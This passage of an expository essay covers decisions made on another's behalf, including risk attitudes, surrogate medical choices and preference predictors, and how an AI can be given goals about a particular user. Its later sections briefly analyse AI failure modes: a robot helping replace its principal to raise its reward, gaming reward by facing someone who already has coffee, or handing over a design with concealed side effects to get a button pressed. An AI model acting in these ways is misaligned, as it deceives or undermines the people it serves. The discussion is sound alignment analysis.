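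Rob cannot tell these two explanations apart by offering Hana this one gamble, but he could ask how far she would walk for money she was certain to get. With square-root utility, the first 40 euros add 6.3 units of utility and the next 60 add only 3.7, so she would walk further for the first 40. If every euro matters equally to her, she would walk further for the 60. Health economists have a similar problem when they measure how bad an illness is by asking what risks people would take to avoid it, because the answers also depend on how people feel about risk.

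The explanation matters because few would dispute that Rob should use Hana's utilities when he is getting money for her to spend, but it is much less clear whether he should also adopt her beliefs or her caution.

### Whose credences?

Now suppose that Hana and Rob both value every euro equally and neither minds risk. The organiser of an outdoor fair wants to rent Hana's espresso machine. He offers either 40 euros now, or 100 euros if the fair goes ahead and nothing if rain stops it. Hana thinks the chance of a dry day is 1/2, which makes the second offer worth 50 euros. Rob has just seen the forecast and thinks the chance is 1/4, which makes that offer worth 25 euros. Hana is on a plane, so Rob has to answer for her.

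Rob should take the 40. Hana wants the money, and has no particular wish for her out-of-date beliefs to decide whether she gets it. She would have changed her mind if she had seen the forecast, so Rob is using the credence she would have with his information.

That argument does not entitle Rob to use his own credence whenever he and Hana disagree. If they had both seen the forecast and he was just more pessimistic about the weather, he would have no such reason to prefer his opinion to hers, and it is her money. If Hana had told him to take the second offer whatever the forecast was, ignoring her would mean overruling a decision she had made with the possibility of bad news in mind. And if he could reach her, he could tell her what he knows and let her choose.

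A related dispute is whether what people ought to do depends on their evidence. Kiesewetter (2011), in *“Ought” and the Perspective of the Agent*, discusses Frank Jackson's example of a doctor, Jill, who is treating a minor skin complaint. Drug A will probably relieve it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. If she ought to do whatever is actually best, she ought to give whichever drug is the complete cure, and so she knows that she ought not to give A. Yet A is the only responsible choice. Kiesewetter concludes that what she ought to do depends on the evidence available to her. He says it depends on evidence rather than belief because otherwise people could escape a duty by refusing to believe an inconvenient truth.

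On this view, Rob's evidence counts because he is the one acting, but his unsupported hunches do not. Kiesewetter thinks advice seriously challenges this view. A colleague who knows that C is the cure would naturally tell Jill that she ought to give C, even though her evidence favours A. Rob avoids this difficulty because he is like an adviser who can carry out the advice himself.

However, one should not always adopt the credences of someone better informed. *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle* (Bovens, 2024) describes a card game that the philosopher Anna Mahtani devised. The dealer secretly makes one of three players "the mug", who gets a joker, and another "the lucky player", who gets an ace. The third gets a joker or an ace depending on a coin toss. Before looking at her card, Alice has a credence of 1/2 that the dealer has dealt two aces. Any player who sees that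 she has a joker lowers this credence to 1/3, and any player who sees that she has an ace raises it to 2/3. Alice therefore knows that the mug, after looking at her own card, will have more information than Alice and a credence of 1/3. But Alice should not adopt that credence, because the same argument would support adopting the lucky player's credence of 2/3.

Mahtani's explanation is that the mug does not know she is the mug. If she found out, her credence would return to 1/2, because only the coin toss would matter. Bovens thinks it is simpler for Alice to average the credences of everyone she trusts. In *Replies to commentators*, Mahtani (2024) answers that Alice might trust only the mug, for instance if she suspected that seeing an ace made people giddy. Averaging would then give 1/3 again. Rob could make a similar mistake by deferring to "the gloomiest forecaster in the country". She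 knows far more about weather than he does, but he has picked her out by her gloom.

### Whose attitude to risk?

*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* isolates attitudes to risk by assuming that the decision-maker and the person affected, whom Thoma calls the patient, agree about probabilities and about how good each outcome would be. One treatment will certainly shorten the patient's life by two years. The other has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise doesn't shorten it at all. The second has the lower expected loss, 1.8 years, but it seems reasonable to prefer the first. If patients may rationally choose either, a decision-maker might be free to apply any reasonable attitude to risk (which Thoma calls the permissive view), or might have to apply one particular attitude to everybody (the required view) or adopt the patient's own (the deferential view).

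Philosophers' intuitions conflict about whether to defer to the other person's attitude to risk. Buchak thinks we take ourselves to be required to defer. Bovens thinks it perfectly reasonable to choose more cautiously for other people than they would for themselves, even if they would be rational and fully informed, because a decision-maker may feel unable to let something terrible happen when he is responsible. Thoma replies that if the aim is to spare the decision-maker guilt, he is no longer choosing purely for the other person, and that if the attitude to risk is instead his to choose, it is unclear why he may choose only a more cautious one.

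There are two main arguments for deference. One is that a person's attitude to risk helps determine which gambles are in her interest. The other is that respecting her autonomy means choosing as she would. Philosophy and Medicine's *Should doctors take more risks when treating risk seeking patients?* reports that Nicholas Makins applies the deferential view to doctors, holding that they should consider patients' attitudes to risk as well as their preferences about outcomes.

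Thoma thinks the answer depends on what an attitude to risk is. Suppose Rob gambles on behalf of a cautious Hana and wins her the 100 euros. If she values security for its own sake, he has still deprived her of something she wanted, and the usual reasons for respecting her other values apply to her caution too. But if her caution is only her way of pursuing money, she has everything she wanted. Her caution might then be like a habit of always taking the left of two identical lettuces, which someone shopping for her has no reason to copy. She might even like having a representative who is more daring than she is.

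The lettuce example understates the importance of deference, because the shopper gets the same salad either way. If Rob gambles and loses, Hana has nothing, and she can complain that he took a risk with her money that she would have refused. He could reply that he chose another rational way of pursuing her ends, but that would be a poor defence. Thoma allows that deference may matter more when, as here, someone stands in for a person who would normally have chosen for herself.

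If Rob doesn't know how Hana feels about risk, Buchak recommends that he adopt the most cautious of the reasonable attitudes, because no reasonable person could fault him for being too cautious within those limits. But Hana might well object if Rob turned down an excellent gamble, and Thoma notes that Buchak's original argument does not justify treating this complaint differently from a complaint that he took too much risk. *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices* (Hecht 2021) argues that a riskier option is sometimes permissible even if its expected utility is lower. This is easier to justify when the people involved are vulnerable and have only bad options, for example when a gamble offers someone her only chance of a minimally decent life.

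In experiments, people do not consistently follow any of these rules. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, combined 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference between the risks people took for themselves and for others. There were differences within particular areas:

- In medical decisions, people were more cautious for others than for themselves.
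- In interpersonal decisions, such as whether to ask someone out, they were bolder for others.
- With money, they were bolder for others when the choice concerned gains and more cautious for others when it concerned losses.

People usually avoid risks with gains and seek them with losses, so the results for money suggest that both tendencies are weaker when people choose for someone else. *Risk Preferences in Surrogate Decision Making* found a similar effect when participants chose for a stranger, but not when they chose for a friend. A cautious Rob might therefore gamble more readily for a new employer than for himself, but this would not show that he had learned what she wanted. In a 2020 meta-analysis that Thoma cites, Polman and Wu found that people's predictions of what others would choose were largely unrelated to the choices they made for them.

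### Many small choices as one policy

Even if Rob should respect Hana's caution, a company making thousands of robots like him should not necessarily build caution into all of them. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) asks whom such machines act for, and calls this the moral proxy problem. A self-driving car might act for a "low-level" agent, such as its owner, or for "high-level" agents, such as the designers and regulators who control how many cars behave.

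In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre can send its only team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has an even chance of saving three people or nobody. The second option saves more people in expectation, 1.5, but Thoma thinks it would be neither irrational nor immoral to save the one for certain. Now suppose a designer must settle a hundred independent choices like this at once, all in the same way. The safe policy saves 100 people. The risky policy saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100, so insisting on the safe policy now seems unreasonable.

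Her other example concerns a car that must either stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Many drivers would stay in lane to rule out two deaths. But over 100,000 such choices, staying in lane would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200. Designers usually aim to build machines that maximise the expected value of some measure of performance, which implies neutrality about risk. Thoma points out that in doing so they tacitly take the high-level perspective.

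Who receives the winnings also matters in the choice between a sure 40 euros and a coin toss for 100. A hundred independent gambles bring in 5,000 euros on average, compared with 4,000 from always taking the sure sum, and the chance of ending up with less than 4,000 is under 2%. If all the money goes to Hana, the gambles have the higher expected utility even with a square-root utility function, at about 71 to 63. She might reasonably refuse one gamble but tell Rob to accept all hundred. If a hundred machines each gamble for a different person, the average total is the same, but about half of those people get nothing. Each person still faces a single coin toss, and a cautious person would still prefer the 40 euros.

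Thoma accepts that cautious individuals would not endorse the high-level policy. In a traffic jam, by contrast, everyone can see that they would gain from a common rule. If machines should act for individuals, their makers could provide personal settings for risk, but the results would be worse overall. If machines should act for society, companies and governments will decide matters that people used to decide for themselves. It may then seem unfair to hold an owner responsible for a choice that makes sense only as part of a policy she never chose.

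Deferring to everyone's caution can mean rejecting an option that is certain to produce more. Suppose Rob works for both Hana and Omar and can get them 40 euros each, or let one coin toss decide which of them gets 100. The toss guarantees a total of 100 instead of 80, but if Hana and Omar are both cautious, both prefer the certain 40. Someone who cares about equality will also prefer that each gets 40. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* cites results by Simon Blessenohl and others showing that such conflicts also arise where the usual arguments from equality do not apply.

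The case for neutrality depends on the choices being independent, as Thoma stipulates. If a hundred machines each accept the organiser's second offer for the same outdoor fair, one storm will leave all their owners with nothing.

### Can a choice be better for someone under only one description?

Suppose Rob has settled whose credences, utilities and attitude to risk to use. Mahtani argues that whether a choice is better for a person can still depend on how the decision-maker refers to that person. *Names that contain multitudes* (Mahtani 2024) gives an example in which she has promised to finish some marking for a colleague, Dr Brown, but is enjoying an online chess game against someone called Nerdslayer. She expects Dr Brown to benefit if she stops playing and Nerdslayer to benefit if she carries on. She doesn't know that they are the same man, so she expects each option to be better for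 him under one of his names.

Her paper *Frege’s Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* extends the point to groups. A decision-maker has tossed a coin and dropped it under the sofa. She can adopt a policy that gives Chris 10 units of welfare if the coin landed heads and gives Dom 10 if it landed tails, with nothing for the other. Compare this with giving each of them 4. One can refer to the two men by name, or as "the winner" and "the loser" of the toss:

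| Person | Expected welfare from the lottery | Expected welfare from equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Chris | 5 | 4 |
| Dom | 5 | 4 |
| The winner | 10 | 4 |
| The loser | 0 | 4 |

The lottery is better for both people when they are picked out by name, but worse for one of them when they are picked out by the other descriptions. This is a problem for the *ex ante* Pareto principle, on which one should choose an option if it gives some people better prospects than the alternative and nobody worse ones. Mahtani proposes applying the principle only when it gives the same verdict for every way of picking people out in which the decision-maker knows that each name or description fits exactly one person and that together they cover everyone.

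Bovens objects that this repair removes a good argument for fair lotteries. Suppose a dose of medicine would cure one patient but do almost nothing if split between two. Tossing a coin for it seems better for both patients than splitting it. But we can always call the patient who will miss out "Ms Unlucky", and the coin toss is worse for Ms Unlucky. Mahtani agrees that her version of the principle settles fewer cases than people might expect, but she considers the original incoherent.

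Mahtani argues that even contrived descriptions have to count, including "the loser", under which nobody can yet complain. She also has a more natural case. A doctor, Penelope, has one dose of a medicine and two patients, Alice and Belinda. Reception tells her that a Ms Smith arrived first, but she does not know which patient that is. Giving the dose to whoever came first is excellent for Ms Smith, but Penelope must regard it as only an even chance for Alice, although Alice is in fact Ms Smith. Alice knows her own surname, so if she also knew that she was first, the policy would look excellent to her under either name. Mahtani assumes that the decision-maker's credences determine everyone's prospects, and the prospects for "Ms Smith" and "Alice" differ because Penelope does not know Alice's surname.

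Mahtani refuses to favour one set of descriptions, because choosing it would itself be a moral decision. That seems right for a government distributing benefits among citizens. But a delegate may already have made a commitment that settles the choice. Mahtani promised Dr Brown, as a colleague, that she would do the marking, and she owes Nerdslayer nothing comparable. Rob likewise agreed to act for Hana as his employer. If he also plays chess online against a stranger who turns out to be Hana, his job gives him no reason to let her win.

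### Substituted judgement and best interests

These questions matter in practice when patients can no longer speak for themselves. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* notes that at least 70% of deaths in American intensive care follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment, and that only about 5% of patients can make that decision themselves. A relative usually acts as surrogate. Under the standard framework, surrogates should follow the patient's written instructions (an advance directive) if there are any. Otherwise they should use substituted judgement, which means making the decision the patient would have made. If they know too little to do that, they should act in the patient's best interests by choosing the option with the best outcome for her. Countries apply these principles differently.

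Under substituted judgement, the patient's utilities count, and presumably her attitude to risk does too, but it would be odd to include all her credences. If Hana had refused operations because she greatly overestimated their dangers, Rob should ask what she would have decided if she had known what her doctors now know. A best-interests decision need not follow her wishes or her caution, although both may be evidence of what is good for her.

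The main argument for substituted judgement is that people are entitled to have their own values govern their lives, even after they can no longer apply those values themselves. If Hana's religion forbids blood transfusions, her surrogate should refuse one for her, though someone considering only her health would accept it. The argument for best interests is strongest when no one can reliably tell what she would have decided. She may never have thought about the matter, and a surrogate who has to guess may choose what he would want for himself. Judging how much pain a treatment would cause, and how likely it is to work, at least concerns her present condition.

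Surrogates do not always accept the official order, which puts the patient's wishes before her interests. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a survey in which American doctors largely agreed with that order, but also a study in which 78% of surrogates said they focused more on the patient's well-being than on her preferences.

### How well do surrogates predict?

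Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, report their 2006 meta-analysis of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Researchers asked patients what treatment they would want in imagined situations, such as a long coma after a stroke, and separately asked the surrogates to predict the patients' answers. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than those the law would appoint, and several studies found that doctors did worse. Later work is broadly consistent with this; the median accuracy was 71% across the dementia studies in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*.

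It is less clear whether talking beforehand helps. Shalowitz and colleagues found no benefit in the studies they combined, and *I Wish I Knew* cites research finding that, among couples, planning for future care did not predict how well people knew their partners' wishes. But two small studies in the dementia review, with 50 and 60 pairs, found that surrogates were more accurate after discussions of what the patient wanted or valued.

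Raw accuracy can also be misleading. In one scenario in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates predicted with 96% accuracy whether patients would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted it, so someone who always answered "yes" would have scored 97.5%. The surrogates correctly predicted one of the five refusals. Across all four scenarios, surrogates agreed with patients 76.5% of the time, but a statistic that corrects for chance agreement was close to zero.

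Shalowitz and colleagues asked whether a simple rule could predict patients' wishes as well as their relatives could. Drawing on surveys of the American public, they predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if it gave them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. On scenarios suitable for the comparison, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates in 78.4%. The surrogates probably did better than their usual 68% because many of these scenarios were easier than the ones left out. Surrogates who knew the patient were still no more accurate than a rule that used no information about the individual.

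They suggested that a computer could do better by finding which characteristics, such as age or religion, go with which wishes. Such a program would still tend to fail people whose wishes are unusual for someone like them. In one survey, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The simple rule gives that answer for everyone, so it is wrong about people who would want to live on, who most need someone to know them well. A system that learned from Hana's own past choices might avoid some of these errors, but one would have to test it on patients who disagree with the majority, because an average score would not show whether it had.

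More accurate predictions of patients' wishes would not settle who should decide for them. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* describes interviews with 26 experienced surrogates about algorithms that make such predictions. Twenty-one supported the idea, while the other five said they would not use such a tool because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests. Many thought surrogates should determine how the decision was made, and some worried that hospitals might use predictions to deny people expensive care.

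Shalowitz and colleagues suggest letting people state in advance whether they would rather rely on a chosen person or on a predictor. Hana might choose Rob even if she knew that the computer would guess her wishes correctly more often, perhaps because she wants someone who knows her to think about her case. A surrogate who wanted to respect her wishes would also have to consider her wish that Rob decide.

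## How can a machine be given a goal about a particular person?

Suppose now that Rob is a robot that learns what Hana wants by watching her. One way to do this is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes someone's behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it, on the assumption that she is getting what she wants about as well as she can. (A reward function is much like a utility function, but assigns its numbers step by step as events unfold.) Hana walks to the coffee machine every morning, so the program assigns reward to coffee.

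In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) pointed out that a robot should not simply adopt the reward function it has learned from a person, because "we don't want the robot to want coffee!" A robot can want coffee in this sense without craving it, because it will act to get coffee if having some increases its reward.

They considered this flaw easy to fix. The robot should have one permanent objective, to optimise reward *for the human*, and it will get better at this as it learns what the human finds rewarding. They built this into a game in which the robot and the human share a reward function that only the human knows at the start. But the fix works only if the robot can represent "the human" in a way that keeps referring to the right person.

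### Copying a reward from Hana to Rob

The error shows up even in a world with only two features, "Hana has coffee" and "Rob has coffee". After watching Hana, the program might settle on either of two reward functions. The agent-centred one gives 1 if *the acting agent* has coffee and 0 otherwise. The labelled one gives 1 if *Hana* has coffee and 0 otherwise. If there is one cup left, they give these rewards:

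| Who has the coffee | Agent-centred, Hana acting | Agent-centred, Rob acting | Labelled, either acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rob | 0 | 1 | 0 |

As long as Hana is the one acting, the two functions give the same reward in every state, so the program cannot learn from her behaviour which is correct. Once someone copies the functions into Rob, the agent-centred function rewards Rob for having coffee, even though its code is unchanged, while the labelled function still rewards Rob only when Hana has coffee.

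Rob need not learn only labelled functions. Like the centred utility function described earlier, a single agent-centred function covers both Hana and Omar. A program that observes them both and favours simple explanations will therefore tend to choose it, and that choice will describe people correctly. The program will also be able to guess what a new colleague wants. The mistake occurs later, when Rob takes Hana's place as the acting agent. To prevent it, the designer has to fix Hana as the marked individual before handing over the function.

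Researchers often make this choice without remarking on it. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) represents a person's values as a function that assigns values to outcomes, where an outcome is a set of possible worlds. The machine estimates this function and maximises its estimate. The coffee error cannot arise, because a set of worlds does not mark any individual whose place Rob could take. But someone must already have described Hana's morning as "Hana drinks coffee" instead of "I drink coffee". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do the same in an example about making office supplies, where the state of the world records how many paperclips and staples *the human* owns.

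Sometimes, though, Rob should take Hana's place. If she shows it how to grind the beans, she wants Rob to grind them, and a robot that learned to want *Hana* to grind them would wait for her to do it. Likewise, if she wipes up her own spills, Rob should learn to wipe up its own. Rob should adopt her skills and manners while keeping Hana as the one who benefits, but it has to work out which lessons are of which kind, because a recording of her morning doesn't label them.

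### The cup in front of me

Earlier work in AI suggests that removing every "I" and "me" from the robot's software, as a designer might do to prevent the coffee error, would make the robot bad at fetching anything.

In the 1980s, Philip Agre and David Chapman developed deictic representation. A deictic feature picks out a thing by its relation to the agent and its role in what the agent is doing, as in "the cup in front of me" or "the cup I am filling". Their program Pengi played a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees, and it could track the block it was pushing without naming every block. Agre thought that knowing an object's objective identity rarely helped an agent and usually hindered it. Agre (2009) observes in *Representation and indexicality* that when he picks up a cup, one can describe his arm and finger movements concisely only in relation to the cup and the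 ways people use cups.

Such features make a robot faster. To dodge a rock flying at its head, it only needs to detect that something is coming towards it, and identifying the rock or locating its own head on a map would slow it down. They also make its routines more general. A routine for grasping the cup in front of it works for any cup in any kitchen, whereas a routine for grasping cup 17 at a particular spot stops working if somebody moves the cup.

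Yves Lespérance and Hector Levesque developed a logic for knowledge of this kind. In a standard logic of knowledge, an agent knows something if it is true in every possible world that fits the agent's information. Their logic replaces worlds with combinations of a world, an agent and a time, much as Lewis did for belief, and it has special terms for "self" and "now". A robot can then know that a cup is two metres ahead of it without knowing its own location. *Indexical Knowledge in Robot Plans* uses examples from robotics to show that an agent can act on an object without *de re* knowledge of the object or its absolute position, because its relative position is enough. *Indexical Knowledge and Robot Action* (1995) concludes more generally that the knowledge an agent needs for action is usually indexical.

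They also wanted to connect indexical knowledge with objective knowledge, which they illustrate with a robot that uses a map. Suppose Rob sees a cup two metres straight ahead. If Rob also knows that it is facing north and standing at (3, 2) on a map marked in metres, it can work out that the cup is at (3, 4) and tell a robot in another room. If Rob is mistaken about its location, it will send the other robot to the wrong place, but it can still pick up the cup itself.

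However, a deictic feature is a poor way to represent the person Rob works for. If Rob's reward depended on whether "the person in front of me" had coffee, Rob would serve Omar whenever he took Hana's place, and it could earn its reward most easily by turning to face someone who already had coffee. Rob can control its arm with deictic features, but its goal needs a labelled feature, and Rob must be able to recognise when the person in front of it is Hana.

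Researchers disagree about where in the machine the indexical element should go. Ismael and Pollock, in *So You Think You Exist?*, argue that sophisticated thinking in a general-purpose agent requires a mental "I" that refers to the agent without describing it, along with a "here" and a "now". *Now: Between Indexical Thoughts and Indexical Thought* accepts that indexicality is essential to rational action but locates it in the interaction between reasoning and acting, not in the language that stores the agent's beliefs. This is close to Cappelen and Dever's picture of an agent whose intentions name people and whose abilities determine which intentions it carries out. Rob could be built either way without wanting coffee for itself, because that error requires an "I" in the reward function and neither proposal puts one there.

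### Converting "bring me my coffee"

Hana will often just tell Rob what she wants. When she says "Bring me my coffee", she uses two indexicals aloud and leaves two more unspoken, the "you" of any command and the "now" of an ordinary request. To keep what Kaplan called the content of her words, Rob has to change most of them:

| In Hana's instruction | What it refers to | In Rob's version |
|---|---|---|
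| "me" | Hana | Hana (the user) |
| "my" | Hana | Hana's |
| "you" (unspoken) | Rob | I |
| "now" (unspoken) | The time at which she speaks | Nine o'clock on Tuesday |

Rob gets the goal "I am to bring Hana her coffee at about nine on Tuesday." If it failed to convert "me", it would bring the coffee to itself. If it dropped the "you", it might conclude only that somebody should bring Hana coffee, and wait for a colleague to do it. Words like "tomorrow" cause trouble when Rob stores an instruction for later. If it saves "Bring Hana coffee tomorrow" and interprets the note afresh each morning, it will always put the delivery off until the next day.

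Rob also has to convert words like "me" and "my" again whenever it passes a job on. If it forwards "Bring me my coffee" word for word to a second robot, that robot may deliver the coffee to Rob. Even if Rob correctly converts "my" to "Hana's", the request doesn't specify whether she means the cup she left on the counter or her usual order.

A program that turned every "me" into the user and every "you" into itself would still make mistakes. Suppose Hana asks Rob to summarise an email in which Omar has written to her, "Send me the accounts." The "me" is Omar and the unspoken "you" is Hana, but the program would wrongly treat the sentence as an order to send Hana the accounts. Rob has to work out who is speaking to whom, and whether the words are an instruction to it, before converting any pronouns.

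Reports about what people know need similar care. If Hana knows something, it is true, so a program can normally add it to its own store of facts. But suppose someone tells Rob that Hana knows that she herself is next in the queue. Rob cannot store "she herself is next in the queue", because "she herself" refers to Hana only as part of the report. Storing "I am next in the queue" would be worse, because "I" would refer to Rob. Castañeda noticed the logical problem, and *Quasi-Indexicals and Knowledge Reports* (Rapaport, Shapiro and Wiebe, 1997) solves it for a computer system that represents knowledge and reasons with it. The paper gives a single rule for moving from what someone knows to what is true, whether or not the report contains a pronoun like "she herself".

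### Which person is the user?

Converting "me" into "the user" gives Rob a label, but the label still has to be connected to a person. There are at least three ways to do this:

- *A stored identifier*: Rob serves whoever matches a record, such as an account number, a voice or a face.
- *A causal history*: Rob serves whoever played a certain part in its past, such as setting it up.
- *A role*: Rob serves whoever currently holds a position, such as head of the office.

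They usually agree, but each picks out the wrong person in some situations:

| | Omar uses Hana's unlocked phone | Hana makes Omar her successor | Omar takes over with forged papers | A technician sets Rob up for Hana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom Rob should serve | Hana | Omar | Hana | Hana |
| Identifier: Hana's account | Omar | Hana | Hana | Hana |
| History: whoever set Rob up | Hana | Hana | Hana | The technician |
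| Role: whoever runs the office | Hana | Omar | Omar | Hana |

The identifier fails because a record is only evidence of who someone is. Replacing the account with face recognition would stop Omar from using the phone but could accept a twin or a good photograph. Someone could correct the record when Hana hands over to Omar, but then whoever can edit the record, which could include Rob, decides whom Rob serves.

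A causal history is harder to tamper with because nobody can edit the past. For the same reason, Hana cannot use it to hand Rob over to someone else. A causal history is also hard to specify, since many people contribute to a robot's existence.

Identifying the person by role lets the goal pass to a successor, but it can give the machine a bad incentive. If Rob's reward goes up whenever the head of the office has what he or she wants, and Omar is easier to please than Hana, Rob has a reason to help Omar replace her.

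Combining these methods works better than using any of them alone. Rob could start with the person who acquired it as its principal, and accept a new one only if the current principal authorises the change, much as ownership of a house passes from one person to the next. Under this rule Rob serves the right person in all four situations, if it can recognise that Hana isn't the one using her phone and that she never signed the papers. It would still need a way to tell whether she had signed under threat.

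### A mathematical definition of the user

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, has proposed a formal version of the causal approach. She first called it Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) renames it "Physicalist Superimitation" and still describes it as a hypothesised protocol. In outline, the machine would do the following:

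1. It considers hypotheses about the whole universe, described from no particular point of view, and works out which programs are running on each hypothesis. People count as programs for this purpose.
2. It looks for its precursors. A program is a precursor of the machine if it could have acted in a way that would have prevented the machine from ever running.
3. It picks out the user from among its precursors.
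4. It infers the user's utility function from her behaviour and chooses the policy that does best by that function.

Too many agents are precursors. They include the person who pressed the start button, a cat that could have chewed through the power cable, and any distant aliens who could have invaded the Earth in time. Kosoy therefore suggests choosing the precursor in the closest causal contact with the machine, measured by how much the behaviour of each reveals about what the other soon observes. Hana sees every word on Rob's screen and can answer within seconds, whereas those words would take years to reach the aliens.

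The fourth step needs a penalty for complicated utility functions. Otherwise, a function that rewarded Hana for doing exactly what she did would always fit best. If someone takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a basket, the machine should prefer the explanation "she likes red things" to a list of the four items. The machine also considers only the user as she was before it could influence her, so it gains nothing by changing what she wants.

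This design avoids the coffee error because the machine locates a program in the universe and learns that program's utility function without putting itself in the program's place. The rule for choosing whom to serve still refers to the machine, which must look for its own precursors. Robots in different offices could follow this same agent-relative rule and end up with different utility functions of the form U(w).

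The worst difficulty is that the machine may be unable to rule out that it is running inside a simulation whose operator controls everything it observes. On that hypothesis, the operator is a very close precursor and might count as the user. Kosoy first proposed discarding hypotheses that contain suspicious precursors. She later argued that a simulation good enough to fool the machine would have to include a detailed simulated Hana, who would still be in close contact with the machine. She added that the machine should discard any hypothesis on which it finds no user or more than one. She hoped to turn this argument into a theorem but conceded that the machine might not recognize a crude simulation of Hana as an agent at all.

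Another weakness Kosoy lists is that once the machine is confident it has found the user, it defers to her only to the extent that doing so serves the utility function it has inferred. If Hana made Omar her successor, Rob would go on using Hana's utility function and would obey Omar only as far as she wanted it to. This might make no difference on the day of the handover, but it would matter later if Omar gave an order that Hana would have disliked.

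### Trying to do what Hana wants

Once Rob has identified Hana, its goal still has to refer to her wishes in the right way. In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed that an AI system is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. He meant this *de dicto*. Suppose Hana prefers oranges, but Rob thinks she likes apples and goes out to buy some. Christiano counts Rob as aligned because it is trying to do what Hana wants, even though it is mistaken about what that is. On the *de re* reading, Rob would have to be trying to do the particular thing Hana wants, which is to buy oranges, and it is not.

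His definition concerns motives, so learning more about Hana would make Rob a better assistant but not a more aligned one. The *de dicto* goal still gives Rob a reason to learn about her preferences, which a goal of simply buying apples would not. Rob should ask her whether she would like apples or oranges if the choice matters enough to her to justify the interruption.

One objection to the definition is that an aligned machine could still serve Hana very badly. It might sincerely try to help her think through a decision but persuade her with a bad argument. Critics feared the definition would make such problems look like merely a matter of competence, and so less urgent. Christiano replied that these problems are different from alignment, and that people should be able to discuss and rank them separately. That is reasonable, as long as nobody takes "aligned" to mean "safe". The definition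 also leaves open how Rob identifies its operator. Christiano remarks that if an assistant cannot recognise a person, it may make no sense to ask whether it is aligned with that person.

Rob may also be unable to find the things Hana's wishes are about. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* models a person as an ideal agent who maximises expected utility using a causal model of the world. Most variables in her model are latent, meaning that she infers their values rather than observing them directly. Hana sees and smells a brown liquid and infers that it is coffee. She wants it to *be* coffee, and would feel cheated if Rob brought her roasted chicory, even if she could not tell the difference. She may also care whether people she will never meet are happy, even if she never finds out.

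A machine that learned only which situations *look* good to people could go badly wrong. Wentworth imagines an AI system that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. She ranks worlds low if their pictures include news reports of mass graves. The system may conclude that she prefers genocides to go unreported.

Satisfying Hana's actual values seems a better goal for the machine than satisfying her impressions, but her values may involve things that its model of the world leaves out. If she cares about the happiness of ghosts, for example, Rob's model presumably contains no ghosts to make happy. Rob could use Hana's model instead, but that model predicts badly. Wentworth's problem is to identify which variables, if any, in the world or in another agent's model of it correspond to the latent variables in Hana's model. The two-feature world avoided this problem by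 supplying "Hana has coffee" as a given. A real robot has to connect both "coffee" and "Hana" with its sensor readings.

Watching Hana more closely would not be enough, because her behaviour depends on her estimates of the latent variables, not their true values. Her behaviour also reveals nothing about how much she cares about things her choices don't affect.

One commenter on the post, who had been working on the same problem, thinks Rob should learn how Hana forms beliefs as well as her utility function. If Rob became convinced that the moon was made of blue cheese, Hana might have no reason to trust its plans, even if it knew exactly what she valued. How Rob deals with the ghosts should also depend on Hana, because people often discover that something they care about does not exist, and they have views about what to do next. Hana might decide that she had only wanted the old part of the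 building to feel peaceful.

Another response is that a capable AI system will learn from ordinary English what people mean by "coffee". Wentworth replies that knowing what someone means is different from trying to do it. If developers train a system to get a person to press a button, and she promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion generator, the system may understand her perfectly and still give her a design with side effects that she won't notice until she has pressed the button. This is a good reply, but it concerns motivation, and Wentworth concedes that language may help a great deal with finding the right variables. A second post, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, also treats getting a machine to do what we would want as an extra problem. It adds that even a perfect model of human judgement would lead a machine to choose options that look good to people,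 which may not be good.

### Would a machine care about its own kind?

The coffee error could also happen on a larger scale. *On my AI Fable, and the importance of de re, de dicto*, a forum post about a story that its writer had entered in a contest, raises the possibility that a machine could learn human values and end up caring about machines. The writer's argument starts from the observation that people care mostly about other people. A learner could interpret this in three ways:

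- *De re*: people care about humans, that particular species. A machine that adopted this value would care about humans.
- *De dicto*: people care about whoever fits some description, such as being the wisest creatures on Earth. A machine that adopted this value would care about AI systems if they fitted the description better.
- *De se*: each person cares about her own kind. A machine that adopted this value would care about AI systems.

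According to the argument, the *de re* reading is implausible because it would be a remarkable coincidence if people had picked their own species from all those on Earth. The *de dicto* reading requires many different descriptions to all pick out humans. The *de se* reading requires no coincidence and is what one would expect evolution to produce, so a good learner should choose it.

Observation alone cannot refute this, because everyone the learner watches is human, so "humans" and "my own kind" always refer to the same group. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* uses the term "underdetermination problem" for the general difficulty that many different values fit the same behaviour.

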